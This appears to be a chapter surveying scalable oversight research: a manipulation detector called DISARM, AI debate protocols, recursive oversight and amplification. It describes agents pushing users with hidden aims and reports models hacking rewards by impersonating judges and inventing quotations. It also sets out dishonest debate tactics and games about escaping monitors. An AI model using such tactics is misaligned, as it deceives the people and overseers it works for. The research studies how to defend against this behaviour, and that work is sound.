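*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* introduces DISARM, a system that exposes manipulation during a conversation, whereas the assistants described so far mostly look for mistakes. In the experiment, 488 people discussed a topic such as managing money with an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agent had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing the person towards risky financial decisions, and used tactics such as flattery and false urgency. About half of the participants had DISARM, and the others saw an ordinary chat window.

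After the agent's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under each manipulative reply, labeling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open a reply to see the phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary showed a running count for the whole conversation.

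Before and after the conversation, participants used a 0–100 scale to rate a statement that the agent wanted them to believe. Ratings moved 15.3 points towards the agent's view without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Participants' confidence in their ratings rose by about the same amount in both groups.

DISARM also changed how people judged the advice, which matters more for training. Before learning the agent's real aim, participants with DISARM rated the agent's advice as less accurate, less helpful and more biased, and the agent as less ethical and less reliable. In AI Watchdog, by contrast, warnings changed people's choices but hardly changed how often they flagged manipulation. If paid raters reacted as DISARM's participants did, manipulative answers would get less reward.

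Participants challenged the agent's motives in only 4.6% of their messages. In 40.5%, they went along with the conversation without resisting. They also often argued with the agent's claims or asked for more specific advice. The smaller change in beliefs therefore did not depend on people openly accusing the agent of manipulation.

These results come from a nearly perfect detector. Before each reply, the agent wrote a plan naming any tactic it would use and any hidden aim, and DISARM took its tags from that plan. The researchers had first tried having a language model identify tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its labels agreed with those of two human annotators at only 0.01 to 0.11, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.35 to 0.49. A developer who doesn't know that a model is manipulative has no plan to read, so a real version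 of DISARM would need a much better detector than that language model.

Every agent in the experiment was manipulative, so the experiment did not test what happens when DISARM wrongly flags an honest one. The opening notice might have made people suspicious of any advice. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, and the belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among participants with DISARM. But participants answered these questions after learning that the agent had deceived them, so the drop does not measure the effect of the warnings alone.

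False alarms could be common even with a good detector. Suppose 2% of answers are manipulative, and a detector flags 80% of those but also 5% of honest answers. Only about a quarter of its flags would then be correct. Training would still favour honesty on average, because a manipulative answer is 16 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. However, if the false alarms are mostly for warm or emotional language, the policy will learn to avoid that language even when it is appropriate. It may also learn to manipulate people in a neutral tone.

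To measure these costs, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with honest agents, using a detector that sees only the conversation. They could then compare how much the flags lower ratings of honest and manipulative advice.

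## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

A critic trained on human approval may learn to sound thorough instead of reporting the flaws that matter. In debate, a second model earns reward when the rater decides that the first model is wrong, which gives it a direct incentive to expose the first model's errors. The first model can reply, which gives the rater some protection against invented flaws.

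Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the method in *AI safety via debate*. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Two models, which can be copies of one model, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which model said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so the game is zero-sum, and training makes both models better at winning.

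The models choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to defend a false one. Most experiments, however, assign one side the wrong answer to see whether it can win. As in ordinary RLHF, a reward model can learn to predict the verdicts, so people don't have to judge every debate. After training, a debating model can answer questions without an opponent.

### Narrowing a dispute to one line

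Suppose a company wants to know whether a 300-page supply contract lets it cancel an order without paying a fee. The judge has no time to read the contract. The two debaters are usually called Alice and Bob. Here, Alice answers yes and Bob answers no.

1. Alice quotes clause 14, which lets the buyer cancel any order with 60 days' notice.
2. Bob replies that Schedule C adds a cancellation fee.
3. Alice replies that Schedule C covers only custom-made goods.
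4. Bob points to line 8 on page 212, which applies the fee to all orders under the contract.

The judge reads only line 8 of page 212 and declares Bob the winner. Alice's quotation was genuine, and a rater who saw only Alice's answer would probably have approved it. If a later amendment had deleted line 8, Alice could have won by pointing to the amendment. Each debater gains by raising whatever the other left out.

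The debate stays short because it follows one line of argument. A complete answer might have to cover every clause about cancellation, but Bob needs only one clause that defeats Alice's claim. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on a vast tree of possible continuations. One game between two strong players is still evidence about that move, and a novice can count the final score.

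The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who lies should expect to lose, and both debaters do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small test, with an image classifier as the judge. The judge identified handwritten digits from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these games, the debater arguing for the wrong digit had to name it before the first pixel appeared. When that debater could change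 its answer during the game, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%.

The debaters could show the judge misleading pixels but could not falsify a pixel's value. The contract example depends on the same protection, since the judge can open page 212 and read it.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues also asked how hard a problem a debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure, H, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and assumed that both debaters play perfectly.

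| What H examines | What H can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Whether H accepts it | P |
| The question and one model's evidence, x | Whether some x makes H accept | NP |
| The question, x, and an opponent's objection, y | Whether some x makes H accept whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of alternating statements | Whether the first player can always win | PSPACE |

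Irving and colleagues match ordinary reinforcement learning with the complexity class NP, because a person has to be able to check the answer a model finds. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially many steps.

Counting prime numbers shows how the extra rounds help. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat this until a single number is left after 40 halvings. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

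The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know which half contains the error, which could mean recounting billions of primes. The theorem also assumes a well-chosen judge. For every problem in PSPACE, perfect play gives the right answer with some polynomial-time judge H, but not with every judge. A person with a consistent bias is a different H, and perfect debaters would argue to win that person's verdict.

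Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They hope that people judge well enough for the debaters' skill to be the main limit. They list several reasons why people might not, including the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits their existing beliefs.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested the method with human debaters and judges, often on physics problems. They found and countered several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Cross-examination countered this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which could not adapt its answer because it did not know how the debate had continued.

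Researchers found no fix for obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further only produces more claims, nearly all of them true.

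To the judge, a debate about a long argument with a hidden error looks much like a debate about a correct one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees ten sound steps, one debater who says the argument is probably fine, and another who insists that it has an error somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were correct and the opponent were dishonest.

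Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain why a missing factor is so hard to find. The physics problems worried them more. They describe a strategy for the dishonest debater that seemed to work for all the questions they studied. The debater picks a subclaim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

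This undermines the hope behind the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano had expected debaters to show a judge small parts of an argument too large for anyone to read, and so establish that the whole argument was sound. They concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that this debater has the resources to verify.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

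Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) responded in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by requiring Alice to write out the entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads all of it and names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. "Doubly efficient" means the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

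Flaws cannot stay hidden in this protocol, because Bob can examine every step and predict what a person would think of it. But the protocol requires a complete argument in a form that people could check, given enough time. Such an argument may not exist for an expert's trained intuition, or for the reasoning of a model that solves problems in ways people do not understand.

People also disagree, so the protocol has a version for uncertain judgments. In one example from the paper, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study, estimating that three in four people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

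The number of judgments this takes grows with K², where K measures how far small errors in individual judgments can shift the final conclusion, but not with the length of the argument. The constant factor is so large that, with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. The protocol therefore proves that a limit exists but is not practical to use. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols of this kind that need one prover and no opponent.

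*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate meant to avoid writing out the whole argument. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to assign probabilities to them, not find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she predicted its direction correctly.

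Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and says that one of the ten must be false, so the whole claim fails. If Alice picks one at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from obfuscation.

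Bob could use the same move against an honest argument. If a correct proof has 100 essential steps, Bob can claim that exactly one is wrong and give each step a 99% chance of being right. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice has little to gain. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice succeeds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in judging the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion.

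Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so Bob would have to be off by 25 percentage points on each of them. This corresponds to ρ = 4, where ρ is the maximum ratio of the error about the conclusion to the error about each subclaim. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100.

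Alice can win by telling the truth if the argument is stable and she can answer its subclaims. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, giving up some usefulness to avoid approving a hidden error. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels into which the debaters divide the claim. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256 of a point, which is a weak training signal. The proof also shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no way to train one, because its procedure for constructing Bob requires the right answers.

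Both protocols rely on people's judgments at the final step. The 2023 paper allows for random variation in those judgments but leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. The 2025 paper also leaves such errors to future work. So if a debate ended on a question that all raters get wrong, neither protocol would correct the error.

### Hidden texts and early experiments

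Some early experiments used QuALITY, the same dataset as Wen and colleagues' reading task. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave human judges debates of one or two turns, written by people, and found that the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read the source text but hid it from the judge. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where the rater hears only from the model being rated. Debate did better than consultancy when skilled humans debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

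Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again giving them a text the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no hidden text, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered the question directly.

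When the judge cannot see the story being debated, debate looks better for reasons that have little to do with argument. The judge learns something from every genuine quotation, whoever supplies it. If software also confirms which quotations are genuine, some of the improvement comes from the software. Consultancy is a fairer comparison than no help, because a consultant can quote too. But a consultant defending the wrong answer has no reason to quote the passage that refutes it. To isolate the value of the arguments, researchers could give another group of judges the same verified quotations without the arguments.

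The hidden-text result still matters where raters see only part of an AI's work, as in Lang and colleagues' CUDA example. It provides much less evidence about raters who have all the facts but lack the expertise to interpret them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debate as a way to label training data. The judge was an AI that saw both the problem and the proposed answer. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

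### People judging debates without a hidden text

In two recent studies, no text was hidden from the human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to assess factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 participants. The study covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had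 never existed.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with an assigned answer and three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant chose between the two answers before and after the session.

| Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with judges' votes combined | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

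The improvement with debate was statistically significant, and consultancy made no reliable difference. This is the best evidence so far that hearing both sides helps people even when neither side has a secret document. It is weaker evidence that debate works better than consultancy, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages also imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so chance could explain the nine-point gap in their final accuracy.

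Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, they were right 61.3% of the time after reading the debate, but 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, which was the case for about 28% of judgments. A developer could train only on these high-confidence judgments, though a model might then learn to make judges confident.

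Debate helped AI judges much less than it helped human judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who hope to replace human judges with cheaper models therefore can't assume that debate will help those models as much as it helped people.

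### When the more persuasive side wins

The central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, does not require truth to be more persuasive by itself. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 study of one-sided persuasion, language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were initially unsure. Falsehoods did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Any advantage for honesty with unsure judges would therefore have to come from the opponent's rebuttals.

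In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can overcome that advantage. Their 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, which meant repeating an early framing, relying on logical fallacies, using needless jargon, or writing at greater length. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others.

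These styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any one style. Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had been manipulative. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, against 63% for the others).

A shift of 8.6 points towards the wrong side would lower the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges from 57.6% to 49%, though this comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions. Speaking order had a larger effect on Liu and colleagues' participants, who were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Developers can remove the advantage of speaking first by having the debaters speak simultaneously, as Carro and colleagues did.

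However, Liu and colleagues wrote the manipulative speeches after the ordinary debate and left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. Debate is supposed to provide that defence. They also kept only manipulative versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. That selection probably enlarged the effect, but training would also select for tricks that succeed.

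Competition between debaters can cancel a judge's bias if both sides can exploit it. If long speeches win votes, both debaters can make them, and neither gains an edge. The verdict then depends on the evidence again, provided the judge can still find it. But training still rewards long speeches, because a debater who shortens its speeches when its opponent doesn't will lose votes. Training could thus produce fair verdicts but also a long-winded, overconfident model, which people would then use without an opposing debater.

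Competition between debaters can fail to expose a false answer when judges are biased towards it. Suppose a debater arguing for the truth beats one arguing for the false answer with probability t. If both debaters give the false answer, each wins half the time, so a debater gains by switching to the truth only if t is above 50%. At t = 40%, both do best by giving the false answer, and neither has a reason to expose it.

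In one experiment with AI judges, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about each topic. It chose the right answer 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. A belief set by instruction is probably harder to change than most people's opinions, but some raters hold false beliefs just as firmly.

Using several judges helps only when their errors differ. If three judges are each right 58% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 62% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority vote is right about 43% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. In Carro and colleagues' study, people gained nothing more from discussing the debate after reading it. In panels made up of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The pattern reversed when the panels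 mixed different models.

### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments only prompted models to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained models to win debates. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human rater. The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers so they could tell when a model was fooling the judge, but kept those answers out of the training reward.

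In the baseline, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were correct. In the debate version, the model that solved the problems also learned to act as a critic. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge. It claimed authority, said that problems were flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell.

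With debate, the judge kept roughly its earlier accuracy for much longer, and the solver did not develop the same tricks. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline (72.6%) and a model trained directly on the known answers (77.3%). Its accuracy also stayed near that peak, which is more useful because developers without known answers could not tell when to stop the baseline's training before accuracy declined.

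Debate used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions, which may explain some of that stability but does not obviously explain the higher peak. The critic also had to learn alongside the solver. Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, so developers who never update their critic may see no benefit. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than showing it one.

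The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with these limits, the critic ignored an instruction to confirm correct solutions, because it got more reward for attacking them.

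When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply reduced the damage from this manipulation. The judge became more reliable, and the solver's accuracy rose nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge, although the solver also used capital letters and accusations.

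Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy rose in that experiment, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. It is therefore unclear how often debate training reduces reward hacking, even in mathematics. Advice, summaries and research plans may be harder still to judge, because the judge cannot check them by calculation.

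Kenton et al. trained their debaters but used an AI judge, while Carro et al. and Liu et al. used human judges but did not train the debaters. RLHF still lacks an experiment in which debaters are trained on human verdicts and the judges are then tested to see whether they have become easier to fool.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before relying on it.

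Such an argument works only if training brings the debaters close to their best possible play. Irving and colleagues worried that training might cycle instead, with both debaters becoming honest and losing the ability to expose lies, so that one could then win by lying again. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles, but their critic stopped improving early. It learned only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions itself.

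Honesty must also be a winning strategy with the judges that developers use in practice. This requires judges whose biases do not favour false answers. It also requires either debaters that can find the flaws in each other's arguments or a protocol that still works when they can't. Finally, the debaters must not help each other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honest behaviour but rejected the idea because the models could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

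The model also has to stay honest after training, when it faces new questions and nobody is arguing against it. The setting has to tolerate some mistakes, because even the prover-estimator theorem guarantees correct answers only to most questions. A few wrong answers may be acceptable in a literature review, but not in a system where one successful deception could do lasting harm.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying systems that developers have already built. Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Applying this practice to debate would mean mixing questions with known answers into training and checking whether judges still reach the right verdicts as the debaters improve. Kenton and colleagues could track judges' accuracy continuously because all their problems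 had known answers.

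## Recursive oversight

A debater can expose only the flaws it can find. Paul Christiano, who helped develop both RLHF and debate, described a similar limit on oversight in general, known as the informed oversight problem. An overseer can reliably reward good work only if it can learn what the worker knows about that work.

Suppose a company trains an AI to make original paintings. The AI can invent a picture or copy an obscure one with small changes. A rater who has never seen the obscure painting gives both the same score, so if copying is easier, training favours copying. To prevent this, the rater only needs to know that this picture is a copy, not the whole history of art, and the AI that copied it has that information.

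An overseer can see everything an AI sees and still misjudge what it does. For example, an AI that guards a computer network may have learned from past attacks that a certain pattern of traffic is dangerous. If the AI lets such an attack through, an overseer who doesn't recognize the pattern can look at the same traffic and approve.

Undetected manipulation is the central case for informed oversight, because a worker that can predict what its overseer will miss can cut corners there. An overseer with as much information as the worker could give such work a lower score. Informed oversight offers less protection against errors that the worker hasn't detected either, such as a small model's ordinary programming mistakes.

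Recursive oversight combines a person with several AI helpers, in the hope that together they know at least as much as the model they are judging. Asking the model itself is unreliable, because training on human judgments cannot distinguish an honest answer from a prediction of what people would believe.

### Iterated amplification

Suppose an AI has written a 200-page report concluding that an old bridge can carry heavier lorries. A person with an hour to judge it puts questions to several copies of a model:

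1. Which measurements does the conclusion depend on? The strain readings in chapter 6.
2. Does chapter 6 use all the readings in the raw data? No, it leaves out 60 of 10,000.
3. Why? The notes say that the sensors were faulty.
4. How do the 60 compare with the rest? Of the 100 highest readings, 55 are among them.

The person now has good reason to reject the report, although no copy had to judge the whole bridge. A copy could also split its own question, for example by having other copies check the sensors' maintenance records.

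Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turn this way of answering questions into a training method called iterated amplification. They write Amplify^H(X) for a person, H, working with several copies of a model, X. Training runs four processes in parallel:

1. H answers questions by putting sub-questions to copies of X, and software records each step.
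2. Another model, H′, learns from these records to choose sub-questions and combine answers as H does.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give the same final answers in a single step.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions a person could answer alone. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use X to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, though it may reach its answers in a completely different way.

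*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a safeguard in which the person and the copies of X also inspect X as it changes during training. This would solve the informed oversight problem if questioning several copies could bring out everything one copy knows. But X may have learned patterns from its training data that no series of questions would reveal, as in the network example.

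One clear advantage of imitation over RLHF is that X gets no reward for persuading anybody. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei suspect that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the team's judgments and train X to maximise it, which would again reward X for being persuasive.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested iterated amplification on five toy problems. In one, a table maps each of 64 items to another item, and the model must find where an item ends up after a number of moves, such as 20. The model can find where the item is after ten moves, then where that item goes in another ten. It learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

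However, a program rather than a person split the questions in these experiments. The simplest questions also went to a source that always answered correctly, so the lowest level had no blind spot that could carry over to later levels.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes keeping the rating step of RLHF but giving the rater better helpers at each stage. People first train a model, A₁, on a task they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them judge the work of A₂, which helps them judge the work of A₃, and so on.

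For the bridge report, people could train A₁ to compare a data file with an analysis and list what the analysis leaves out. They can check these lists themselves when the files are short. A₂ could then learn to review a single chapter, and raters would use A₁'s lists to judge its reviews. A₃ would write whole reports, and raters would use A₂'s reviews to score them.

Leike and colleagues give the example of training an AI to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so helpers summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel. The method assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

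The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks one aspect of the work, the new model may change that aspect in any way that raises its score. In the bridge example, raters who receive high-quality reviews of the calculations might still approve a report that exaggerates how certain its conclusion is. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits, but the second model can miss things too.

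### How errors build up over ten levels

Suppose a correct judgment has to pass through ten levels, each of which preserves it with probability 0.95. If the levels fail independently and no errors are corrected later, the judgment survives with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Branching makes this worse, because when an answer depends on three sub-answers, each with a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is only 86%.

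The result changes a great deal if later levels repair some of the errors they inherit. Let p be the share of judgments that are correct at one level, and c the share of inherited errors that the next level repairs. The share correct at the next level is then

0.95 · (p + c · (1 − p))

| Share of inherited errors repaired at each level | Correct after ten levels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 81% |
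| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 94% |

With any fixed rate of repair above zero, accuracy eventually levels off instead of falling towards zero. Both proposals need something like this repair, but they rely on different assumptions.

Iterated amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei point out that X can still learn from the copies' combined work even if ten of them do only 10% better than one. In their experiments, the team of person and copies was slightly less accurate at one depth than X was at the depth below, because the team needed several correct answers from X. In some tasks the program also returned a question mark when the answers from the depth below were inconsistent or inconclusive, which stopped some errors from spreading.

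Recursive reward modelling relies on evaluation being easier than production, and on a training process that dampens small mistakes. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such a process exists, but suggest using groups of models or helpers trained to look for errors. They argue that if errors stay bounded, one can show that the whole series of models is aligned through a proof similar to mathematical induction, by showing that the first model is aligned and that each aligned model ensures the next one is too.

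Taking a majority vote among independent copies is a simple way to correct random errors. If three copies each answer correctly 95% of the time, their majority vote is right 99.3% of the time, and about 93% of judgments are still correct after ten levels. Reliability amplification is Christiano's term for the general aim of reducing an AI's failure rate in this way. But as with panels of debate judges, voting makes errors more likely on questions that most copies get wrong. When every level shares a blind spot, c is close to zero for exactly the errors that training rewards.

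### Summarising books from summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tested recursive oversight on whole books. OpenAI split each book into short passages and trained GPT-3 to summarise them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. At each stage, people compared two summaries, seeing only the text the model had received, which was often a series of earlier summaries. Collecting the data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

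For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated summaries of it on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. The raters sometimes gave human-written summaries these scores too, but on average they rated the model's much lower.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any individual stage, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A rater at the next stage, who saw only that summary, would have had no reason to reject a new summary that repeated the error.

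The errors were unintentional, and GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, many of which can read a whole book at once. But a model trying to get the proposal into the final summary would need to mislead only one rater, at the lowest stage. Anyone who doubts a claim can trace it through the summaries to the original text, but this safeguard works only if someone doubts the claim, and it doesn't help with omissions, which leave no claim to trace.

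### Criticising the critics

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested whether judging gets easier at each further level of critique. One person answers a question, another compares two answers, a third compares two such critiques, and so on. Everyone also gives their own answer, which makes accuracy easy to measure. The 32 participants had university degrees, and each task had 64 multiple-choice questions.

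| Level | English reading | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| Critique of answers | 58.1% | 82.5% |
| Critique of critiques | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| Third-level critique | 67.2% | 93.8% |

Some of this improvement comes from extra work, because a third-level critique uses the output of six earlier steps. With about the same effort, a majority vote among second-level critiques scored 63.0% in English and 91.2% in mathematics. Third-level critiques beat that vote by about four points in English and less than three in mathematics, where each question is worth 1.6 points.

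People then judged answers and critiques from two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on questions where the models outperformed them. In the mathematics test with the larger model, people answered 43.8% of the questions correctly on their own, 68.8% after comparing the model's answers, and 70.3% after comparing its critiques. The model's own answers were right 63.3% of the time. Comparing critiques of those critiques lowered people's accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject, though most of these changes were only one to three questions.

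The study provides little evidence about blind spots, because the researchers removed every question that a model always got wrong. Also, no model had learned to win the participants' approval.

AI critics did much worse. When Qwen2.5-14B received one right answer and one wrong one, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time, and its accuracy was about the same at higher levels. When both inputs were wrong, it recovered the right answer only 1% to 2% of the time, so c in the earlier formula was almost zero. These were small models with no special training as critics, and current models may do better, but adding levels does not by itself correct errors.

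### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. Language models played games in which a Guard tries to catch or resist a Houdini. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer. In Debate, a judge has to choose the right side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape from its monitor.

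Each model gets a score as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H, using the Elo system from chess:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

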